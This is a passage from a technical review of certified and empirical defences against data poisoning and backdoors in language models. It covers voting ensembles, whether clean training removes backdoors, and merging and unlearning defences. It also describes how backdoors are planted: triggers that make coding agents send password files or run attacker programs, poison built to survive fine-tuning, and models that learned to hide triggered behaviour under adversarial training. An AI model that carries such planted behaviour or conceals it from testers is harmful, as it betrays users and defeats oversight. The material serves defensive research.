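For the digits, a model trained on 20 images is wrong half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such models is usually right. For photographs, which are harder to classify, adding shards reduced the certificate as well as the accuracy, because the models agreed less.

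Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, repeated the comparison on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One model trained on all the data classified 52.5% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the data was split into 3 shards and to 18.3% with 16. As a rule of thumb, they suggest estimating how many examples one model needs to reach acceptable accuracy, then dividing the size of the dataset by that number to get the maximum number of shards.

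Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of shards grew, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model. The 16 models took longer to process the 50,000 test images, at 119 seconds instead of 15.

Later variants get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, in a fixed pattern that limits the example's total influence. Run-off election adds a second round of voting. Temporal aggregation trains each model on data from a different period, which limits attackers who started late or were active only briefly.

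If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models need as little data as possible to learn the task. Better voting rules may then add little, and models that need less data would help more.

Voting reduces accuracy much less when the models can share trusted data. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change only the labels of images. All the models could then learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each model needed its own shard only for the labels. With 1,000 shards, the vote was 89.0% accurate instead of 44.5%, and the certificate covered 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images.

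### When fewer shards certify more

The basic certificate assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a shard's model. This assumption keeps the certificate valid but can make it far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many label changes would switch each shard model's vote to each other class. They then found the combination of switched votes that changes the overall result with the fewest label changes.

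With ten shards, the basic certificate can't exceed five changes. On the small photographs, the new calculation certified a median of 219 label changes with ten shards and 173 with 1,000. On the handwritten digits, the median was 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the vote, so the researchers asked whether splitting the data helps when the underlying model is already robust.

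These experiments cover only attacks on labels, and most of the calculations treat the network as infinitely wide so that a formula can give its trained behaviour. The results hold only approximately for real networks. The experiments include no comparable result for a language model trained on poisoned text, so a developer of one still has to rely on the pessimistic assumption and use many shards.

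### Why generated text is harder

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, while a language model writes a series of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Suppose the models vote on each token of the sentence "Take the 9.15 train from platform 4". The certificate for "4" assumes that the earlier words stay the same. If poisoned training data changes "9.15" to "9.45", the models vote on the platform number from a different input, and the certificate no longer applies.

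Voting on whole answers avoids this, but separately trained models would rarely agree word for word, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) proposes a set of certificates for generated text and distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker who makes k changes can't alter the output at all. Validity means that the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output, though the wording may change in other ways. In one example, about cleaning a kitchen counter, the answer can begin with either "You" or "To", but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

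The ordinary voting certificate already gives stability for a single token. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduced Targeted Partition Aggregation, which computes the fewest poisoned examples needed to make a chosen token win. Each poisoned example moves one vote from the leading token to the target. Once the leader is tied with the second token, the attacker has to take votes from both, then from the third as well when all three are tied, and so on until the target wins.

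For example, suppose 20 models split 10, 9 and 1 among three harmless tokens. One poisoned example could change the winner, so the stability certificate is k = 0. A harmful token with no votes would need at least seven poisoned examples to win, four to take votes from the first token and three to take votes from the second. It would then lead by 7 votes to 6 and 6, so the validity certificate is k = 6. Validity is therefore often the more useful guarantee for text, where several harmless wordings compete and the vote is close.

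Ghitu and Wicker extend the certificates to longer outputs in three ways:

- **Token by token.** The models vote on one token, all continue from the winner, and vote again. The certificate for the whole passage is the smallest of the individual ones. This works because the first token to change would have to change while everything before it was still the same, and its own certificate rules that out. But every model has to wait for all the others at each token.
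- **Phrases.** Each model writes several tokens alone before the vote, which means fewer pauses. However, trivial differences such as "platform 4" and "platform four" now split the vote, so long phrases can get weak certificates.
- **Several prompts or turns.** All prompts share one training set, so an attacker can't choose a fresh set of k poisoned examples for each one. An optimisation program calculates how many of the prompts one attack could affect at once.

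The third certificate guarantees that some number of prompts in a group are safe, without identifying which ones. For conversations, Ghitu and Wicker count an attack as successful only if the harmful output persists through every turn. This test suits a user who asks "Are you sure?" before acting on advice, but it would be wrong for an agent that has already transferred money after the first turn.

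### Certified tool calls

The largest experiment tested an agent that chooses which tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each shard. They then calculated how many changes an attacker would have to make to get the agent to issue a different valid tool call.

The median was 249 changes, which is about 0.5% of the training data and close to the maximum possible with 500 shards. The paper counts each added or deleted example as one change, so replacing one counts as two changes and the median corresponds to about 124 replaced examples.

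The vote chose the correct tool in 67% of test cases, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. The certificates can be high while accuracy is modest because the models can agree on the wrong tool, and a user can't tell from the certificate alone whether they have.

More importantly, Ghitu and Wicker did not train one model on all 50,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. The image results suggest that the loss could be large, but it may be smaller here because every model began from the same pretrained checkpoint and had much less to learn from its shard.

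The vote was also slow. Running the models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the single model. Running them all in parallel could cut the time to about 0.3 seconds if the developer had enough hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the rest of the computation, which made the vote up to 5.9 times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

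### Certified preference training

In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of human preference data into 20 shards and trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on it. A vote among 20 models can certify stability against at most nine changes. The table gives the range across the three models for the first token of the answer. That token matters because many attacks on safety training work by replacing an opening refusal with an opening agreement.

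| Guarantee for the first token | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot change, basic vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| Cannot change, with run-off election | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Cannot become the harmful token | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Cannot become the harmful token, calculated over groups of 100 prompts | 100% | 100% | 93–99% |

The last row is much higher because one attack with nine poisoned examples can't target every prompt in the group equally well. That row is a good measure of average safety, but the row above it is the relevant one for someone worried about a particular prompt.

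The guarantees cover only short stretches of text. With run-off voting, the part of an answer that no attacker could change averaged about 8 tokens at k = 1 and about 1 token at k = 9. The validity certificate ruled out the harmful continuation for an average of 20 to 25 tokens at k = 1 and 8 to 9 tokens at k = 9. With the group calculation, this average stayed above 21 tokens even at k = 9.

Later phrases sometimes had larger certificates than earlier ones because the models converged on stock refusals. So a large certificate may just mean that the models have learned to give the same bland answer. Ghitu and Wicker suspect that having little data in each shard makes this more likely.

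They also tried an existing backdoor attack, poisoning 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" made the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They measured the attack's success as the share of triggered responses that mentioned the subject, minus the share for a model trained on clean data. With the vote, success fell from 48.9% to 5.7% for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and Tesla, and from 40.5% to 2.9% for the Qwen model and immigration. The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, to 5.7% or less.

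This is far beyond what the certificate covers, since poisoning 10% of the data would put poison in every shard. Voting may still help partly because an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples, and splitting the data leaves fewer in each shard. Wang and Feizi saw this with images. The certificate for their 16 models covered at most eight changes, but with 32 poisoned images, voting still reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 22.5%. With 384 poisoned images, it reduced the rate only from 98.3% to 97.3%.

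Shorter training could also explain the result of the preference experiment. To keep the total amount of training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard's model for 250, so the shard models may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor. The attack measurements don't show whether the shard models, voting together, learned the intended preferences as well as the single model did.

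### Inputs that contain a trigger

Researchers disagree about whether voting protects against backdoors, because they are referring to different guarantees. Wang and Feizi write that it does, while Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) write in *PECAN* that the ordinary certificate does not.

In the earlier example, a backdoor makes a model answer in Welsh after "seven copper kettles". A developer who computes certificates on ordinary test questions might find a median of 249. None of those questions contains the trigger, so the median gives no information about what happens when the phrase appears.

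The developer can instead compute the certificate on each live input. Suppose someone sends a question containing the phrase, and the models vote 440 for English and 60 for Welsh. The lead is 380, so k is 189. If the training data contains no more than 189 poisoned documents, an ensemble trained without them would also have answered this question in English. This guarantee applies to a triggered input even if the developer doesn't know that the phrase is a trigger.

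If the attacker placed 400 documents and corrupted 400 models, the vote would be 400 to 100 for Welsh, and the Welsh answer would get a certificate of k = 149. The certificate would still be true, since it applies only when there are at most 149 poisoned documents. But a user who looked only at the number might trust the answer, so the number is useful only when compared with a realistic estimate of how many documents an attacker could poison.

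The live certificate also doesn't cover any effect the added words have on a clean model. An odd phrase can change an answer without any poisoning, but Wang and Feizi explicitly assume that it won't. Zhang and colleagues want a stronger guarantee, that a model trained on poisoned data will give the triggered input the same answer a clean model gives the original input.

To achieve this, PECAN adds a second check to the vote. For each model, it tries to prove that no trigger up to a given size could change the model's answer. Models that fail the check abstain, and each abstention counts against the winner. If N₁ models provably support the winner, N₂ the runner-up, and N₃ abstain, the certificate is

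k = (N₁ − N₂ − N₃) / 2, rounded down,

with a small adjustment for ties. On average, PECAN reduced the success of two known backdoor attacks from 90.2% to 0.7% and from 66.4% to 2.2%. The tests used small images and malware files, where "up to a given size" has a clear meaning. A trigger in text could be a topic, a writing style or a situation, and it is much less clear what to check.

For short texts, *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides up the words instead of the documents. A hash function assigns every word in the vocabulary to a group, and each classifier is trained and run on only the words in its group. A trigger word such as "kettles" can then affect only one classifier, even if the attacker has poisoned thousands of examples with it. On one set of film reviews, the attack success rate was 17.5% with TextGuard and above 90% with every existing defence tested.

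The certificate here assumes a limit on the number of words in the trigger, not on the number of poisoned documents, which makes it attractive when the attacker can poison many documents. But each classifier receives only a few words from each text, in sorted order. That may be enough to judge whether a review is positive, but it is not enough to write a paragraph.

Ghitu and Wicker don't treat triggers as a separate attacker capability, and they list triggered backdoors among the problems their certificates don't resolve. Their attack test shows that voting can weaken a backdoor in practice, but it doesn't extend the proof to backdoors.

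### What pretraining would require

In both of Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, all the models start from the same pretrained checkpoint, and the certificates assume that it is clean. If the checkpoint contains a backdoor, every model inherits it. The models could then vote unanimously for the attacker's output, which would receive the largest possible certificate. If a team downloads a checkpoint from strangers, voting protects the team only against poison in its own fine-tuning data.

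To cover pretraining as well, a developer would have to split the pretraining data. To certify k = 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining, the developer would need at least 501 shards even if every model agreed. If a tenth of the models always chose the runner-up, the developer would need 627.

Splitting 260 billion tokens into 501 shards leaves about 0.52 billion in each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 26 million parameters, while the full dataset would support one of 13 billion. Running all 501 small models would take about as much computing per token as running the large one, since their parameters also add up to 13 billion. But models that small write barely coherent text, and a vote among them can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Even with 15 trillion tokens, each shard would support a model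 of only about 1.5 billion parameters.

A few shards might still be worthwhile without a useful certificate. Each of five 52-billion-token shards would support a 2.6-billion-parameter model, which is within the range of sizes Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker's 250 documents would be split into about 50 per shard, and in those tests even attacks with 100 documents failed. If the attacker couldn't predict the assignment, corrupting a majority of the models would take between 500 and 1,250 documents in total. This estimate extrapolates from single models, and the certificate for five shards covers only two changes. The attacker would also need only a few times as many documents, while the released model would be much smaller.

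### One model for each source

Random sharding works poorly when one supplier contributes a lot of data, because that supplier's examples end up in every shard. A developer who knows where the data came from can put each source in its own shard. A dishonest supplier can then corrupt only one model, however many examples they poison.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this for generated text. They fine-tune one model on each source and combine the models' predictions for every next token. The simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability any model gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A token that only one source's model favours therefore stays unlikely. A more cautious rule starts from the base model's probabilities and changes them only where all the fine-tuned models moved them in the same direction.

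To avoid running all the models for every user, Narang and colleagues use the combined predictions to write new answers to all the training prompts, then train one fresh model on those answers. The developer releases only that model, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

In one test, two sources both taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to end its answers with a joke. Each source also used lists of numbers to teach a hidden preference for a different animal. The final model included a joke in 86% of its responses, but its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. This is encouraging because such lists contain little that screening could detect.

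In another test, four models learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. With the more cautious rule, the final models gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of test responses, and their accuracy on the requests was at least 86.4%, up from 65.8% before fine-tuning. This test included a comparison with a model trained on all the sources together, which also learned the task but gave bad advice more often.

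The rule required all four models to agree, so one clean source was enough to block the bad advice. The same rule can also block useful skills that one source leaves out. Requiring only three of the four to agree restored a skill missing from one source, but it let harmful advice back in. With the looser rule, the number of bad responses out of 80 rose from 1 with one bad source to 13 with two and 36 with three.

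*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a stricter method that accepts a whole answer only if several models could plausibly have produced it, and otherwise gives no answer. When Narang and colleagues tried it on models that each began every response with a different planted word, it gave no answer to any request.

Narang and colleagues offer no certificate. They did not test suppliers who know the combining rule and write their data to get around it. In the medical test, they trained all the bad models on the same bad data, so the experiment doesn't show how independent real suppliers would be. Their method fails if one attacker poses as several suppliers. It could also fail if honest suppliers all generated their data with the same compromised teacher model, because the resulting models would agree on the planted preference as readily as on the task.

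## Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Later training on clean data often weakens a backdoor, but it can take a great deal of data, and in one recent experiment it had almost no effect. Developers already train on carefully chosen data after pretraining, so it would be convenient if this removed any poison the model had learned. The fine-tuned ensembles in the voting experiments depend on something like this, because their certificates assume a clean pretrained checkpoint.

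### Two results from 2024

*Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to show a planted behaviour, such as writing insecure code, after a trigger, and then put them through standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training, which targets the unsafe behaviour directly, taught some models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it.

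However, Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only post text on the web can't do that. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then gave the models supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

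The researchers tested four planted behaviours, each in separate models. Three depended on a trigger: one made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt (which might contain private instructions), and the third made it answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a product or a false claim. All but the harmful answers survived post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still had an effect when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The other two survived only in the sense that the poisoned models differed measurably from clean ones.

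A likely reason for the exception is that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes that backdoor. Ordinary post-training does not teach a model to avoid producing gibberish after a strange string.

### Clean pretraining after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested whether more pretraining on clean text would remove a backdoor. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model until the trigger switched the model's output to German almost every time, then continued with only clean text for at least 1,700 steps. At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps is about 3.6 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of its full training run.

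The attack success rate fell slowly and unevenly during clean training. Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison in three ways, each of which produced a nearly perfect backdoor, but the backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

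In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches about 1,000 steps before the end of Pythia's training and used clean text for the remaining steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On that pattern, going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps weakens the backdoor about as much as going from 10 to 100.

Training on clean text also made this backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a string that only resembled the trigger, but this soon became rare. A tester guessing at triggers would have been more likely to find the backdoor before the clean training than after it.

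### What the clean data has to teach

A short calculation helps to explain why some clean training works so much better than other clean training. Let L_b be the model's error at producing the planted behaviour on triggered inputs, so a strong backdoor has a low L_b. Let g_b be the gradient of that error and g_c the gradient on a batch of clean data. After one clean update with learning rate η,

L_b(new weights) ≈ L_b(old weights) − η · (g_b · g_c).

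If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If the clean data has nothing to do with the backdoor, the product is close to zero and the update leaves the backdoor almost untouched. A positive product strengthens it. (Clean data can also help a backdoor form when it is mixed with the poison, as in the homeopathic learning experiments.)

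Souly and colleagues gave a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo examples of German questions answered in English, the opposite of its planted behaviour of switching to German. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, though not to zero. The same treatment brought the rate close to zero in the poisoned Pythia model. But when they poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning, it took about 100,000 unrelated harmless examples afterwards to bring the rate close to zero. The models and behaviours differ, so the comparison only suggests that fewer examples are needed when they oppose the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose such examples, except for behaviours that safety training already covers.

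In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that stopped models from refusing harmful requests. They then trained backdoored models of three sizes on clean preference data about harmlessness. Afterwards, a reward model scored the answers about the same with and without the trigger, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect.

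Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used the calculation above to study coding agents. They planted a backdoor that made the agents send a file of passwords to an attacker when they read a certain comment in code. They then trained the agents on clean software tasks, first with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 situations containing the trigger, with one attempt each.

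| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on what remained. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the rate at which it activated the backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with 100 tests this could be chance. The experiment does not imitate a developer's training very realistically, because the largest model solved 33.7% of benchmark software tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 4.7% at the end.

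These backdoors were not designed to survive clean training. Zhan and colleagues also trained some of the backdoored models further before the clean stages, which strengthened the backdoor and brought its gradient closer to that of ordinary training. With this extra training, the attack on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, and the agent solved as many software tasks as the one with the ordinary backdoor.

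*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Clean fine-tuning reduced a simple backdoor to below 5%, but a backdoor built to resist it survived. In both studies, the attacker controlled how the model was trained, unlike someone who only contributes web pages. The results matter most to teams that download a checkpoint and plan to clean it by fine-tuning.

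### A pretraining backdoor that survived in an agent

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test so far of whether clean post-training removes a backdoor planted through pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They then used three stages of clean training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The stages were supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on safety data, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

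They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in file locations on a targeted company's computers, so the company's own staff might set off the backdoor by accident.

The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 triggered prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of the 32 attempts contained the planted command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the same trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. They also reported how often a single attempt succeeded. The table gives both rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

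| Trigger and attempts allowed | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text, one attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, one attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, none of the later stages made a noticeable difference. The single-attempt rate better indicates what happens in one encounter, and by that measure the agent still ran the attacker's command about half the time. With the rare string, 1.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 32 attempts produced at least one success on 10.5% of prompts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance, that share would be about 44%, so the successes were concentrated in a small set of prompts.

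Clean post-training made this backdoor easier to trigger. Before supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models had averaged 30.2% with the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts, and individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model doesn't yet know the conversation format the agent uses, and that learning this format let the model act on what it had picked up from the poison. A developer who tests for backdoors only before post-training could therefore miss one.

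The poisoned agents produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts on similar prompts without the trigger, and they did about as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data. The clean agents never produced the command.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. With the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so a difference in the number of poisoned documents can't explain the trend. But results varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model's final rate with the ordinary trigger. Extending the trend to models hundreds of times larger would be a guess.

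Smaller amounts of poison had much weaker effects. The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 poisoned documents, mentioned earlier, comes from a single run of the largest model with the rare string, and only 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. Another single run with 50,000 documents gave a lower rate, 0.8%, so these small figures are noisy. All five runs with 250 documents, which is enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, gave 0.0% and did not produce a working agent backdoor, at least at these sizes.

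The experiment did not include midtraining, a final phase of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data that many developers now run before post-training. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how well poison survives this phase. The closest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who continued training on clean text. Their results suggest that midtraining would weaken a backdoor but not reliably remove it. However, they tested a different planted behaviour, and the clean text came immediately after concentrated poison.

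### Planting a known backdoor and breaking it

Ordinary clean training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, so researchers have designed training methods to neutralise backdoors they haven't identified. If a developer knows which documents were poisoned, unlearning is another option. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposed MB-Defense, in which the developer plants extra backdoors. This is meant to make the model process the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers in a similar way internally, so that training it to ignore the known triggers also makes it ignore the unknown one.

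The method has two stages. In the first, the developer invents four triggers and pairs each with a meaningless string of words as the response. Each pair replaces 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the developer trains on the result, including whatever poison it already contains. In the second, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and makes copies with the invented triggers inserted. Let x be a clean request, y its proper answer, x_d the request with an invented trigger, and y_d the meaningless response. Training then minimises

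loss = CE(x, y) − λ · log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) ).

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, which keeps the model answering normal requests. The second term rewards the model for preferring the proper answer to the meaningless one when an invented trigger is present. In it, π is the probability the model gives to a response, and σ is a function that rises smoothly towards 1. Kim and Lee set the second term's weight, λ, to 0.1.

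They tested four kinds of trigger, each with two planted behaviours: rude answers and unjustified refusals. In every case, the attacker had poisoned 20% of a set of 52,000 instructions. The table shows how often the attack made Llama 2 7B answer rudely, based on one answer to each of 218 triggered requests. Fine-mixing, an older method from 2022, replaces a random half of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the result.

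| Defence | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.3% | 1.8% |
| Fine-mixing | 10.1% | 80.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| MB-Defense | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The results for refusals and for the newer Qwen3-8B were nearly as good, with no attack succeeding more than 3.7% of the time. The method also worked when the trigger was a natural phrase, "As my personal assistant". The poor result for clean fine-tuning is only limited evidence against it, because 128 examples allow only a few dozen updates. The comparison does show that a small set of clean examples can be much more effective when the developer uses it with this method.

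MB-Defense reduced the model's general ability somewhat. Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions after training on clean data, compared with 76.6% to 88.9% after MB-Defense, although the poison itself caused part of that drop. The defence added little computing time. On four A100 processors, its first stage replaced a normal fine-tuning run of five to eight hours, and its second added less than an hour.

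The method's success depends on the number of invented triggers. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using four triggers kept every attack's success rate at or below 0.5%. With one trigger, the sentence-structure attack still worked 99.1% of the time, and with six, the four attacks worked between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that too many invented triggers teach the model a general rule that anything odd in a request calls for a special response. A developer facing an unknown attack would have no direct way to tell how many triggers to use.

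The evidence for the internal explanation is also mixed. After the first stage, the attacker's triggers and the invented ones shifted the model's internal activity in directions that overlapped far more than chance would produce. But for the rare-token and inserted-sentence triggers, substituting a harmless token or sentence produced about as much overlap, so the overlap could partly reflect how the model reacts to any unexpected insertion.

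Kim and Lee tested only backdoors planted through the same fine-tuning data that received the invented triggers. If the attacker's backdoor came from pretraining, the model would have learned it long before the invented triggers and in a different format, and the two might not merge. The tests also used over 10,000 poisoned examples, many more than some attacks need.

### Diluting a backdoor with a clean model

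Another approach, model merging, combines the weights of a suspect model with those of a clean one. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues designed such a defence for customers who send a pretrained model and their own data to an outside company for fine-tuning. The company might return a model with a backdoor, but the customer still has the original model and data.

The customer fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on about 10% of the data, using a small adapter to save computing, and merges it with the returned model. In the simplest form of merging,

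merged weights = t · (clean weights) + (1 − t) · (suspect weights),

where t is between 0 and 1. Lethe by default follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the two versions performed about equally well. When the merged model is in use, software also adds short dictionary definitions of key words in each request to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

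To see why merging can work, write the original weights as θ₀. Suppose fine-tuning for the task changed them by u in the suspect model and by v in the clean one, and the backdoor added a further change b. Merging in equal parts gives

θ₀ + (u + v)/2 + b/2.

Both models learned the same task, so u and v largely agree and the merged model keeps the skill. Only one model has the backdoor, so merging halves the backdoor's change, which may then be too small to alter the output.

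Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters against eight attacks, including some that plant backdoors by editing weights directly. The table compares Lethe with earlier defences on one of the harder attacks, in which several triggers have to appear together. The model is Llama 2 7B, and its task is to name the emotion in a short message. Fine-pruning (2018) removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. Neural attention distillation (2021) trains the suspect model to imitate another model's internal attention.

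| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean messages | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.3% | none |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 100% | 93.1% | 227 minutes |
| Fine-pruning | 14.0% | 78.9% | 38 minutes |
| Neural attention distillation | 17.1% | 89.8% | 174 minutes |
| Lethe | 3.1% | 93.0% | 34 minutes |

Merging accounted for most of the improvement. Without the added definitions, the attack success rate was 12.9%. In the classification tests, Lethe kept every attack's success rate below 7%. It was less effective against a chatbot backdoor triggered by a scenario spread over several turns of conversation. On a DeepSeek model, it reduced that attack's success rate from 75.0% to 16.0%.

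An attacker who knows about the defence can partly resist it. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the backdoored weights to counteract merging, the attack success rate after the defence was 15.3%, though the paper elsewhere gives 8.6% for what appears to be the same test. Hiding the trigger in the dictionary definitions gave a success rate of 13.5%. When the customer had no trustworthy data and used examples written by GPT-5 instead, the defence still reduced the original attack's success rate to 6.7%, but accuracy fell to 86.2%.

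None of these experiments included a backdoor from pretraining, and the formula suggests that merging would fail against one. The backdoor would already be part of θ₀, so the suspect model and the clean copy would both contain it, and averaging them would leave it at full strength. Fine-mixing has the same weakness if the clean weights come from the original pretrained model. The added definitions don't depend on where a backdoor came from, so they might still help a little.

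Removing a pretraining backdoor by merging models would require a similar model without the poison. Weight averaging generally works only for models that started from the same checkpoint, so a separately pretrained model wouldn't work. An earlier checkpoint from the same run probably wouldn't work either, because shuffling spreads the poisoned data throughout pretraining.

### Teaching a model to ignore triggers

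*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) targets backdoors that insert a bad step into a model's written reasoning. It trains the model to look for triggers itself. A clean helper model writes examples in which a request contains an odd symbol or phrase, along with answers that point out the oddity, state that it will be ignored and then solve the problem normally. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, preference training discourages the model from following triggers and from raising false alarms about ordinary requests. The developer needs access to the model's weights but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, and the finished model needs no extra checks on each request.

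Truong and Le's method was built for backdoors planted by fine-tuning or by misleading examples in the prompt, not for those from pretraining. It also relies on the trigger looking out of place. An ordinary file location, like the trigger that worked best in Hu and colleagues' agents, hardly stands out, and an agent that ignored file locations would be useless. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* also gives reason for caution, because it taught some models to recognise their triggers without removing the planted behaviour.

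Developers could test all of these defences on a pretraining backdoor without a frontier-scale budget. Hu and colleagues have published their code, and their largest model took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 H200 GPUs.

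## Testing a model for planted behaviour, before release and after

Some backdoors survive clean training, so a developer also needs to search the finished model for planted behaviour. This search is called a behavioural audit, and it can examine the model's outputs or its internal activity. Ordinary evaluation is a poor substitute because its prompts don't contain the trigger, which is why Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones.

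### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers pick 10,000 prompts at random from a large collection, run each one once and see no bad output. If the true rate of bad output across the collection is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/10,000, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. If they run n prompts and see no bad output, the limit is about 3/n for large n.

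This guarantee is modest even for ordinary prompts. A service answering a million requests a day could produce nearly 300 bad outputs daily without contradicting the test result.

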